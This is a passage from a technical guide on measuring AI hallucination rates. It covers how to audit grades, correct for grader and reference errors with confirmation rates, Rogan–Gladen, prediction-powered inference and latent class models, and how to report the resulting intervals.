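### A fair re-check

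A fair re-check needs a sample of the agreements, reviewers who don't know which verdict they are testing, and rules that nobody can adjust after seeing the results. For a test with 1,000 answers per model, it could go as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a false answer, which sources are acceptable, which date the answers refer to, how to treat unresolved cases and how many answers to check.
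2. For each model, take all the disagreements or a random sample of them, and a random sample of the agreements.
3. Mix the two groups and add some questions with known answers.
4. Give reviewers the question without the model's answer or the reference value, and have them record what they find.
5. Show them any further evidence, without revealing whether it supports the model or the reference, and record the second verdict separately.
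6. Apply every correction to the reference at once, grade all the models again, and publish the rates before and after.

The fourth step guards against persuasion. In the DeepFact audit, the AI fact-checker was wrong in 23 cases, and in four of them specialists who had been right deferred to it. Moore and Marquis cite similar evidence from surveys, where results were biased when interviewers went back to respondents to reconcile conflicting answers.

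Keeping reviewers blind throughout would also deprive them of useful evidence, though. When the fact-checker was right, the same DeepFact specialists corrected 32 of their 40 mistakes, because it had found evidence they had missed. Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the evidence keeps most of that benefit and makes it possible to count how often the evidence changed their minds. The search for evidence has to be as thorough for the agreements as for the disputed answers, or reviewers will find fewer of the shared errors.

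Disputed items can change before the re-check. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a medical laboratory retested the disputed samples without knowing the original results, but by then the samples had been in storage for longer. Facts and web pages also change between the first grading and the re-check, so the rules should fix a reference date.

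Reviewers should spend a good part of their time checking agreements, even though most will turn out to be true. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose they check all 100 disagreements and 300 of the 900 agreements, and find three false answers among the 300. The estimated hallucination rate is again 6.9%, and the Wilson interval for the agreements puts it between 6.3% and 8.6%. If they find no false answers among the 300, the interval still allows up to 1.3% of the agreements to be false, so the rate could be as high as 7.1%. If they check only 30 agreements and find none false, the rate could be above 16%.

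## Correcting the rate with an audit sample

Once reviewers have checked random samples of both the marked and the passed claims, a tester can correct the hallucination rate and calculate the uncertainty of the result. Suppose a model makes 2,000 claims and the grading program marks 300 of them, or 15%, as false. Reviewers check 100 of the marked claims against evidence outside the database and find that 70 are false. They also check 200 of the 1,700 passed claims and find that 4 are false.

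In these results, 70% of the marked claims and 2% of the passed ones turn out to be false. The corrected rate is the average of these two confirmation rates, weighted by the size of each group.

0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.105 + 0.017 = 12.2%

### The variance, term by term

Let w be the share of claims marked false, a and b the confirmation rates for marked and passed claims, N the number of graded claims, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of marked and passed claims that reviewers checked. The corrected rate is wa + (1−w)b, and its variance is approximately

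w²a(1−a)/n₁ + (1−w)²b(1−b)/n₀ + (a−b)²w(1−w)/N

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers checked only 100 marked claims | 0.15² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 | 0.0000473 | 32% |
| Reviewers checked only 200 passed claims | 0.85² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 200 | 0.0000708 | 48% |
| The program graded only 2,000 claims | 0.68² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000 | 0.0000295 | 20% |
| Total | | 0.0001475 | |

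The square root of the total is 1.21 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 12.2% ± 2.4 points, or 9.8% to 14.6%. The usual interval for the uncorrected rate, 13.4% to 16.6%, is narrower only because it is calculated as if every grade were correct, and it doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

Nearly half of the variance comes from the passed claims, although reviewers found only four errors among them. Each passed claim in the audit represents 8.5 claims, while each marked claim represents three. One more error among the 200 passed claims in the audit would therefore raise the corrected rate by 0.4 points.

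The table includes the last term because testers usually want to know how the model would do on similar claims. If they care only about these 2,000 claims, that term disappears and the other two shrink, since reviewers have checked a third of the marked claims and an eighth of the passed ones. The interval is then 10.3% to 14.1%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have a different formula for the same problem. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. It uses sensitivity and specificity, which a tester can estimate by scaling the audit up to all 2,000 claims.

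| | Marked false | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False in fact | 210 | 34 | 244 |
| True in fact | 90 | 1,666 | 1,756 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity (Se) is 210/244, or 0.861, and specificity (Sp) is 1,666/1,756, or 0.949. If π is the true hallucination rate, the program correctly marks a share Se × π of all claims and wrongly marks a share (1−Sp)(1−π). Adding these together gives the measured rate:

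Measured rate = Se × π + (1−Sp)(1−π) = (1−Sp) + (Se+Sp−1)π

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (measured rate − (1−Sp)) / (Se+Sp−1)

For the audited model, this is (0.150 − 0.051)/0.809, which is again 12.2%. The two methods have to give the same result here because they use the same four cells.

### Applying the audit to a second model

Audits are expensive, so a tester may want to reuse the results for a second model whose measured rate is 8%. The two methods then give very different estimates.

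| Method | What it assumes is the same for both models | Estimate for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 3.55% |
| Confirmation rates | The share of marked claims and the share of passed claims that are false | 7.4% |

The assumptions can't both hold. If the program's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, only 38% of the second model's marked claims are false, not 70%, because a more accurate model makes fewer false claims to catch but just as many true ones to flag by mistake. If 70% are still false, sensitivity must have fallen to 75% and specificity must have risen to 97.4%. Sampling error alone gives each estimate a margin of more than 2 points, and that margin doesn't include the error from a wrong assumption.

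Statistical offices have the same difficulty when they train a program to classify records in one month and keep using it in later months. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, worked out the bias of the confirmation rates when the true rate changes but sensitivity and specificity don't. In their formula, the bias is a fixed fraction of the change, with the opposite sign:

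Bias = −δ × T / (w(1−w))

Here δ is the change in the true rate, w is the measured rate in the audited data, and T is π × Se(1−Se) + (1−π) × Sp(1−Sp), with π also from the audited data. In the example, the fraction is 0.45. If the second model's true rate is 3.55%, it is 8.65 points below the first model's. The confirmation rates move the estimate toward the first model's rate by 45% of that difference, or 3.9 points, to 7.4%. A larger audit wouldn't reduce this bias.

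Meertens and colleagues therefore advise against using confirmation rates for a series of months without new checked data for each month. They found that this method is still more accurate than the Rogan–Gladen estimate when the true rate has barely changed or the classifier is poor, because the Rogan–Gladen estimate then varies too much from sample to sample.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. With a specificity of 0.949, the program would mark 5.1% of claims false even for a model that made no false claims. Any measured rate below 5.1% therefore becomes negative after correction. For example, a measured rate of 4% becomes −1.4%. This can happen by chance, but it may also mean that the program's specificity is higher for the new model. Rounding the result up to zero would hide this possible difference in specificity.

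Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report an extreme case in *Catching One in Five*. The automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects, so the formula could give only a corrected rate of zero or less. They also show how much the corrected rate depends on specificity, which nobody has measured. If a check flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of the defects, the corrected rate is 50% with a specificity of 100%, but 33% with one of 95%.

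### Shared errors break both methods

Both methods fail if the second model repeats more of the database's false values than the first. In the earlier reversed ranking, model A's true rate was 4.3% and model B's was 9.7%, but B's measured rate was only 6.7% because B repeated most of the database's errors. A complete audit of A would find that 45.8% of its marked claims and 0.5% of its passed claims were false. Applying those confirmation rates to B gives 3.6%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 2.4%. Both corrections move B's rate further from the truth and still rank B ahead of A.

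Real grading data show a similar reversal with a different cause. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The results below are for one of the judges, Mistral Large.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
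|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate audits | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen and 1.09 for Gemma, while random guessing would give 1. Because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this sum minus 1, a small difference in error rates can greatly change the corrected rate when the judge is weak.

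Fiedler recommends comparing the sums for the two models before sharing a correction, but passing this check does not ensure that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference between the sums included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

In the running example, the formula divides by 0.81, so it magnifies errors less. But a one-percentage-point error in specificity still shifts the second model's estimate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in sensitivity shifts it by only 0.04 points. When a tester reuses a Rogan–Gladen correction for a model that rarely hallucinates, an error in the false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than an equal error in the miss rate.

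### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. For a hallucination rate, the tester audits a random sample of all claims and subtracts the grader's average error from the measured rate:

Corrected rate = measured rate − (false alarms − misses) / audited claims

If the audit matches the four-cell table, 4.5% of the audited claims are false alarms and 1.7% are misses. The corrected rate is then 15% − 4.5% + 1.7%, or 12.2%. Reusing this correction for the second model would give 5.2%, between the other two estimates, but would assume that the grader's net error is always 2.8 points.

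A later version, PPI++, adds a tuning weight λ:

Corrected rate = false share in the audit + λ × (measured rate outside the audit − measured rate inside it)

With λ = 0, the tester ignores the grades and uses only the audit. With λ = 1, the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value of λ depends on how informative the grades are and is about 0.58 in the example.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes/no grades and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method of this kind can be. They also give a second, equally precise estimator. With yes/no grades, it amounts to applying the audit's confirmation rates to all the claims, which is how the 12.2% was calculated.

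The table shows the 95% margins that each method would have in the example with 300 audited claims.

| Method | How the tester draws the audit | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | At random from all claims | ±4.0 |
| Audit alone, ignoring the grades | At random from all claims | ±3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | At random from all claims | ±3.3 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | At random from all claims | ±2.7 |
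| Confirmation rates | 100 marked and 200 passed | ±2.4 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the grading program. Sampling marked and passed claims separately for the audit helps because a simple random sample would contain only about 45 marked claims.

### What the comparisons found

Researchers in official statistics had already found that correcting with confirmation rates usually works best when the audit sample comes from the same data. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias*, calculated the typical error of several methods with an audit of 1,000 items. In one case, half of the items belonged to the class of interest, and a poor classifier correctly labeled 60% of one class and 70% of the other. In the other case, 98% of the items belonged to one class, and the classifier correctly labeled 97% of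 them and 94% of the rest. This second case resembles a test of a strong model with a true hallucination rate of 2% and a measured rate of 4.8%.

| Method | Typical error, poor classifier | Typical error, good classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.00 points | 2.82 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.00 points | 0.60 points |
| Audit alone | 1.58 points | 0.44 points |
| Confirmation rates | 1.51 points | 0.36 points |

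Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for language-model judges. They simulated datasets of 2,000 items, varied the true rate and the judge's accuracy, and labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

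They then used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The data covered three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and the judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. They repeated each analysis 1,000 times, using a random tenth of the votes as the audit sample. The 90% intervals for a model's share of wins were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

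Even in the best of these results, the judges' verdicts seem to have contributed almost nothing, because their sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.14 to 1.46. By the textbook formula, a tenth of the votes alone would give intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points. A database lookup is usually a much better grader than a model guessing which answer people will prefer, but it is always worth comparing the corrected interval with the one from the audit alone.

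Lee, Zeng and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first posted in 2025). In their simulations, the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. With 1,000 graded and 200 audited answers, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. They then kept accuracy on the test data at 50% and varied accuracy on the audited data from 25% to 75%. This biased the estimates from prediction-powered inference and the confirmation rates, but not those from Rogan–Gladen.

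That result depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. The simulation guaranteed this, but Fiedler found it to be untrue for real models, so the papers differ mostly on whether the assumption is realistic. A tester who audits every model separately doesn't have to settle that question and can use the most precise method.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a Rogan–Gladen estimate from an unlimited number of graded answers is more precise than the audit alone. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena data met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The condition is strict when errors are rare. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 96% when the true hallucination rate is 5%, and at least 98% when it is 2%.

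When an audit is very small, it may help to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that the audit makes plausible. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, roughly the same gain as auditing 10% more items. Applying the method within groups of items, sorted by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

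### When the reference is at fault

Research on model judges treats human labels as the truth and the judge as the source of error. In a database-graded test, the judge may compare every value correctly and still give the wrong grade because the record is false. The correction uses the same arithmetic in both cases, but several other things change.

Reviewers have to establish whether each claim is true, not whether it matches the record. If they look only at the claim and the record, as the human judges did in KGHaluBench's fact-level check, the audit corrects the comparison step but leaves every reference error in place, so the corrected rate would accurately estimate only how often the model disagrees with Wikidata.

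Sensitivity also no longer depends on the grading program alone. It was 88% for model A. If A's developer cut its false claims on the clean records from 4% to 1% and the copying stayed the same, sensitivity would fall to 66% even with the same database and program, because the shared errors would make up a larger part of the remaining false claims. The assumption behind reusing a Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore much less plausible here than for a judge whose mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right.

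Repeated grading doesn't correct reference errors either. A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, so averaging several runs can remove some of its errors, but a false birth date in the database remains because every run uses the same entry. Reference errors tend to cluster within an entry, so when several claims concern the same entity, the tester should multiply the variance by the design effect.

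Reference errors are easier to check for when every model answers the same questions, because reviewers can establish the right answer to each question once and use it to check all the models. With ten models and a random sample of 300 questions, reviewers can check 3,000 grades with 300 searches and calculate a separate confirmation rate for each model. There is then little reason to apply one model's correction to another. Reviewers can't reuse answers this way for free text, where each model makes different claims.

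Testers should calculate the corrected rate from the original grades before they fix any false records they find. If they fix the records, grade the claims again and then apply the old confirmation rates, they will correct some of the same errors twice.

### Resampling the errors

A formula is enough for one rate, but most reports also contain breakdowns, rankings and net scores. Statistics Netherlands has a similar problem with turnover by industry, because an error in a firm's industry code puts all its turnover in the wrong total. Van Delden, Scholtus and Burger (2016), in *Accuracy of Mixed-Source Statistics as Affected by Classification Errors*, address this problem for statistics that combine several sources. *Quantifying the effect of classification errors on the accuracy of mixed-source statistics*, from the same office, describes the approach for turnover in the car trade, which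 uses a bootstrap, a simulation that redraws the data many times, to estimate the bias and variance that misclassified firms cause.

A tester can adapt the idea to a hallucination rate:

1. Redraw the 2,000 graded claims at random with replacement, keeping claims about the same entity together.
2. Draw a plausible confirmation rate for marked claims and another for passed claims, based on the audit results.
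3. Recalculate every figure in the report with those rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results for each figure.

If every confirmation rate is equally likely before the audit, the draws for marked claims come from a Beta(71, 31) distribution and those for passed claims from a Beta(5, 197). When each claim is about a different entity, the interval for the corrected rate is roughly 10.2% to 15.2%. This is slightly higher than the formula's 9.8% to 14.6% because, with only four errors in 200 passed claims, the true error rate among them could plausibly be further above 2% than below it. With so few errors, the resampled interval is the better one to publish.

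Resampling can also show where bias is greatest. In a case study of business statistics, Burger, van Delden and Scholtus (2015) found that bias arose mainly in groups that differed strongly from the average of the others. By analogy, if one property has a much higher hallucination rate than the rest, a single pair of confirmation rates for all properties will probably misstate that rate, so the property needs its own audit. Burger and colleagues also found that moving checking effort from small and medium-sized firms to large ones had almost no net benefit, because the added bias offset the gain in precision. Testers who check only well-known entities may likewise add bias that offsets any gain in precision.

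Li, Scholtus and van Delden (2023), in *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics*, developed a bootstrap that also models the data behind the classification. It estimated bias and variance more accurately than a plain bootstrap in nearly all the conditions they tested.

### How many claims to check

The best split between marked and passed claims gives each group a share of the audit in proportion to

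group's share of all claims × √(confirmation rate × (1 − confirmation rate))

In the example, this is 0.15 × √(0.70 × 0.30) = 0.069 for marked claims and 0.85 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.119 for passed claims. About 37% of the audited claims, or 110 of 300, should therefore be marked ones, so the actual split of 100 marked and 200 passed was nearly ideal. Testers who don't know the confirmation rates can check about 50 claims of each kind first, then decide how to split the rest.

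Lee and colleagues use a different rule for Rogan–Gladen, dividing the audit between claims that are actually false and claims that are actually true. In the example, this gives about 68 false claims and 232 true ones. This split is hard to arrange because nobody knows which claims are false until reviewers have checked them.

With the best split and the example's confirmation rates, the audit would need roughly the following number of claims.

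| 95% margin for the corrected rate | With 2,000 graded claims | With 20,000 graded claims |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 170 | 150 |
| ±2 points | 470 | 350 |
| ±1 point | Impossible | 1,530 |

Testers cannot get a margin of 1 point with 2,000 graded claims, because the margin would be about 1.4 points even if reviewers checked every claim. Testers should grade more claims before they enlarge the audit, since grading more takes few resources.

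For strong models, the minimum audit size depends on the passed claims. If reviewers check 200 of them and find no errors, up to 1.9% of all passed claims could still be false, which would be a serious gap for a model with a measured error rate of 4%. If they find no errors in 500, the limit falls to 0.8%, and with none in 1,000 it falls to 0.4%.

Ranking models requires a larger audit than estimating a single model's rate. If two models are audited separately and each corrected rate has a margin of error of 2.4 points, the difference between them has a margin of 3.4 points. Checking the same questions for both models usually reduces that margin, because some errors affect both rates and cancel out in the difference.

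All these margins assume that the reviewers are right. The thesis *Misclassification bias in statistical learning* points out that the correction requires perfect information about the true classes in the audited data. Reviewers who work blind can come closer to that, but when no source is reliable enough to settle the claims, a tester needs methods that estimate the errors of all the sources together.

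### What to publish beside the rate

Fiedler proposes a checklist for reports that use model judges, including the correction method, the judge's error rates and an explanation of what the intervals cover. For a database-graded test, a report should give:

- the measured rate, the number of claims, the refusal rate and the treatment of claims missing from the database
- the database's version and date, and the evidence the reviewers used
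- the audit counts for each model, such as 70 false out of 100 marked and 4 false out of 200 passed, and how the tester drew the samples
- the number of audited claims that reviewers couldn't settle, with the rate if all of them were true and if all were false
- the corrected rate, the method and a 95% interval, with a note on whether the interval applies to these claims only or to similar ones too
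- sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals
- a clear warning if any correction comes from another model's audit, together with the results under both assumptions, such as 3.55% and 7.4%

The audit counts are the most important item to report, because readers can use them with the measured rate to recalculate the corrected rate or try another method. Testers should also release the audited claims and the reviewers' evidence, unless publication would spoil the test for future models. In that case, they can give the material to an outside group to check a sample of the verdicts.

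## Estimating the error when no source is fully trusted

An audit can correct a hallucination rate only if the reviewers can find out which claims are true. For an obscure writer, they may have only a Wikidata entry, a national library's file and a few web pages, any of which could be wrong. Statisticians can still estimate how often each source errs from how often the sources agree, without knowing any of the true answers.

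Latent class analysis treats the truth as an unobserved (latent) variable and each source as an imperfect reading of it, with its own error rate. The usual version assumes that the sources err independently, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

### Error rates from agreement alone

Suppose a tester uses Wikidata, a library file and a web search to look up whether each of 1,000 writers is dead or alive. Wikidata is wrong for 10% of the writers, the library file for 5% and the web search for 20%, but the tester doesn't know these error rates. To keep the example simple, each source is wrong equally often about the dead and the living. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong.

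| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata and library | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Wikidata and web | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| Library and web | 76% | 1% | 77% |

The tester sees only the last column. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of two sources and A₁₂ is their agreement, then

A₁₂ = (1−e₁)(1−e₂) + e₁e₂

which rearranges to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (1−2e₁)(1−2e₂)

There is one such equation for each pair. Multiplying the two that involve source 1 and dividing by the third leaves only e₁:

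(1−2e₁)² = (2A₁₂−1)(2A₁₃−1) / (2A₂₃−1)

For the library file, this is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. The square root is 0.9, so the error rate is 5%. The negative root would give 95%, so the tester also has to assume that the sources are right more often than wrong. Two sources wouldn't be enough, because an agreement of 86% fits error rates of 10% and 5% but also 14% and 0%.

The error rates then show how far to trust each combination of answers. Suppose half the writers are dead, and Wikidata and the web search list someone as dead while the library lists the same person as alive. The odds that the writer is dead are

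(0.90/0.10) × (0.80/0.20) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 1.9 to 1

or about 65%. A majority vote would give the same answer but treat it as certain. A tester who always picks the more probable answer will be wrong about 3.3% of the writers, compared with 5% for the library file alone.

In practice, each source needs two error rates. Wikidata probably misses more deaths than it invents, because a dead writer with an empty death date looks like a living one. The full model gives the probability of any pattern of answers y₁, y₂, y₃ as a sum over the possible true values x:

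P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = Σ P(x) × P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x) × P(y₃|x)

With three sources and two possible answers, the seven unknowns are six error rates and the share of writers who are dead. The eight possible answer patterns give seven independent proportions, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

### Two sources that copied the same page

Now suppose the error rates stay the same, but many of the web search pages have the same origin as the Wikidata entries. Both sources are wrong about the same 80 writers, instead of the 20 expected by chance. Their agreement rises from 74% to 86%, while the library's agreement with each of them doesn't change, so the formula gives very different results.

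| Source | True error rate | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Library file | 5% | 5% | 13.3% |
| Web search | 20% | 20% | 13.3% |

Wikidata looks almost perfect because the web search often repeats its mistakes, while the library, the most accurate source, looks much worse than it is. When Wikidata and the web search both contradict the library, the calculation gives them a 99% chance of being right, but they are actually right 34% of the time. Picking the more probable answer now means following Wikidata every time, which gives the wrong answer for 10% of the writers, twice as many as using the library alone.

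Nothing in the data reveals the mistake. If half the writers are dead, the false error rates reproduce all eight patterns of answers exactly.

The language model under test is a poor choice for the third source because it has probably trained on the same pages. Using it would give its hallucination rate directly, but if it replaced the web search in the example, the estimated rate would be 13.3% instead of 20%. Other language models aren't a safe choice either, because Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes.

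### Earnings records that belong to someone else

Economists faced this problem when they compared survey answers about pay with official records. Those who treated the records as the truth repeatedly found that low earners overstate their pay and high earners understate it, a pattern known as mean reversion.

Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, let the records be wrong too. They used the survey answers and register entries of 400 Swedish workers aged 50 and over. In their model, the register entry is either the worker's true earnings or, after a false link, somebody else's. The survey answer can be of three kinds:

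- It is exactly right.
- It contains an ordinary error, which may depend on how much the person earns.
- It also contains what they call contamination, a further error that might come from leaving out a job or confusing monthly with yearly pay.

Two kinds of register entry and three kinds of answer make six latent classes. Nobody knows which class a worker belongs to, so the model treats the data as a mixture of all six and estimates the size of each. If ξ is the logarithm of true earnings and μ its average, a survey answer with an ordinary error is

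s = ξ + ρ(ξ−μ) + η

where η is random. A negative ρ means mean reversion, because people above the average then report too little and people below it too much.

Kapteyn and Ypma found that substantial mean reversion "largely goes away" in this model. False links alone can produce mean reversion, because they weaken the relationship between survey answers and records. Bingley and Martinello (2014), in *Measurement error in income and schooling, and the bias of linear estimators*, reached a similar result with Danish data. Once they allowed for errors in the register, survey errors in income no longer depended on true income, although errors in years of schooling still did.

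Meijer, Rohwedder and Wansbeek (2012), in *Measurement Error in Earnings Data*, used the Swedish estimates to work out which source predicts true earnings better. They compared the sources by reliability, which is the squared correlation with true earnings. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2021), in *Measurement Error in Earnings Data*, repeated the calculation and got almost identical figures.

| Measure | Reliability |
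|---|---|
| Register | 0.49 |
| Survey | 0.69 |
| Best combination of the two | 0.98 |

Only 4% of the register entries belonged to the wrong person, but those entries varied 2.5 times as much as true earnings. The best combination gives the register almost all the weight near the middle of the earnings range and much less towards the extremes, where an entry is more likely to belong to the wrong person. The 0.98 figure is probably optimistic, since it comes from simulated data that follow the model exactly.

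The same reasoning applies to birth years. If Wikidata and a library file differ by one year, one of them probably has a typing error. If they differ by 60 years, the two entries probably describe different people.

### The share assumed to be error-free

To estimate the model, Kapteyn and Ypma had to decide in advance which workers had no error in either source. They chose everyone whose two figures were within 1,000 kronor a year of each other, which was 14.8% of the sample. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, thought this share was large and fitted the model to 5,971 British employees eight times, varying the share from 0.25% to 17%.

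| Estimate | 0.25% assumed error-free | 17% assumed error-free |
|---|---|---|
| False links | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Mean reversion (ρ) | −0.016 | −0.030 |
| Standard deviation of ordinary survey errors | 0.104 | 0.150 |
| Standard deviation of contamination | 0.571 | 0.754 |
| Correct link but contaminated answer | 26% | 18% |

The size of the survey errors and the share of contaminated answers depend on this choice, but the best-known finding doesn't, because mean reversion stays close to zero throughout.

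The types of error the model allows also matter. Jenkins and Rios-Avila later extended the model so that a correctly linked record could also contain a wrong amount, which makes nine classes. They found larger errors in the records of people with non-standard jobs, private-sector jobs or employers without good payroll systems. Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings*, fitted the original and extended versions to the same British data and to similar data from Austria.

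| | UK, old model | UK, extended | Austria, old model | Austria, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False links | 6.4% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Errors in correctly linked records | Assumed to be none | 32% | Assumed to be none | 43% |
| Reliability of the records | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Reliability of the survey | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

More than half of the apparent false links in the UK data disappear when the model also allows for wrong values in the linked records. That would matter to a tester, who would need to improve the linking program to reduce false links but the database to reduce wrong values. The extended model fits the data better, and in both versions the survey is more reliable than the linked records.

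German data are less reassuring. In *We Might Both Be Wrong*, Martin (2025) fitted the original model to 33,690 pairs of monthly earnings from 6,264 people. She counted a pair as error-free if its two figures differed by no more than a set limit. With limits of 75 euros or less, ρ was about −0.07 to −0.08, so some mean reversion remained. Raising the limit from 75 to 100 euros moved ρ to −0.006 and increased the estimated probability that an erroneous survey answer was contaminated from 18% to 64%. Such large shifts from a small change in the limit suggest that the data can't separate the two kinds of survey error well, so anyone who publishes such estimates should repeat them with several limits.

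### Filling in the truth several times

Official statistics often concern categories, such as whether someone owns or rents their home. Boeschoten, Oberski and de Waal (2017), in *Estimating classification errors under edit restrictions in composite survey-register data*, developed a method for such data that combines latent class analysis with multiple imputation, which means filling in unknown values several times to show how uncertain they are. They call it MILC. It has five steps:

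1. Draw several random samples, with replacement, from the linked data.
2. Fit a latent class model to each sample.
3. Use each model to fill in a "true" value for everyone in the original data, drawing at random according to the estimated probabilities.
4. Calculate the figure of interest from each filled-in version.
5. Average the results and combine their variances.

The total variance is W + B + B/m, where m is the number of versions, W is their average sampling variance and B is the variance between them.

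The method can also rule out impossible combinations. In the Netherlands only tenants can receive rent benefit, so Boeschoten and colleagues set the probability that a recipient owns their home to zero. They had only two sources on home ownership, a survey and a register of buildings, which would normally be too few. Marital status and rent benefit supplied the missing information because both are related to home ownership and the researchers assumed that neither is related to the errors.

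Among 3,011 people, home ownership was 64.5% in the register, 68.3% in the survey and 66.0% in the combined estimate. The model estimated that the survey misclassified 6.6% of tenants and hardly any owners, while the register misclassified about 5% of each group. The published intervals are only 0.03 points wide, although sampling error alone would be about 1.7 points either way. The calculation apparently used the variance instead of its square root.

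The UK's Office for National Statistics published its first trial of the method in January 2023. The trial used school, hospital and psychological therapy records to estimate ethnic make-up, in two categories, for one English local authority. The estimate was 87.9% White, with a 95% interval from 87.7% to 88.2%.

The estimated error rates look doubtful, though. Of the people the model classified as White, each source recorded 12% to 21% as Non-White, while errors in the other direction were 0% to 3%. If those rates applied to everyone, the three sources would show 23% to 31% of people as Non-White, at least about twice the model's estimate of 12.1%. The sources cover different people, which may explain some of the gap. ONS presented the work as a feasibility study and did not compare the estimate with the individual sources. It also assumed that errors were independent without testing this.

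MILC has two other limits that matter for factuality tests. It can't distinguish a wrong value from a false link, so ONS recommends fixing as many links as possible first. It also works poorly when the sources leave a lot of doubt about individual people. A score called entropy R² measures how confidently the model can classify people, from 0 to 1, where 1 means it can classify everyone with certainty. In simulations, Boeschoten and colleagues needed a score of about 0.90 for unbiased small tables with an impossible combination, and about 0.60 to estimate how two variables are related. The five models in the ONS trial scored between 0.65 and 0.89.

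### Several properties from two sources

Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Quality of Survey and Administrative Data with Generalized Multitrait-Multimethod Models*, treat survey and register as equally fallible. Their method needs at least three properties, each recorded in both sources. In its simplest form, the value of property t in source m is

y = τ + λη + γξ + ε

Here η is the true value of the property, ξ is a tendency that affects everything in that source, ε is random error, and τ, λ and γ are constants that can differ for each property and source. In a survey, for example, ξ could be a person's tendency to exaggerate every kind of income. The model separates η from ξ because η links the same property across sources, while ξ links different properties within a source.

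Oberski and colleagues applied a more flexible version to a survey of 2,284 people and their linked records from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The three properties were income from full-time work, from part-time work and from "marginal" jobs paying up to 400 euros a month. The register was more reliable for full-time and marginal jobs, and the survey for part-time work. The survey answers had a strong common tendency that the register lacked. About 5% of cases fell into a group whose recorded values were unrelated to true income. Neither source was best for all three properties, which is a good reason not to rank databases by one overall error rate.

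They also tested the model under 294 combinations of conditions. The estimates changed little when the common tendencies of the two sources were related to each other, and more when a source's tendency was related to the true values. These tests don't cover one source copying individual values from the other. With only two sources, the model can't distinguish a copied false value from a true one, because it treats whatever the sources share about a property as the truth.

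### Wikidata, a library file and a web search

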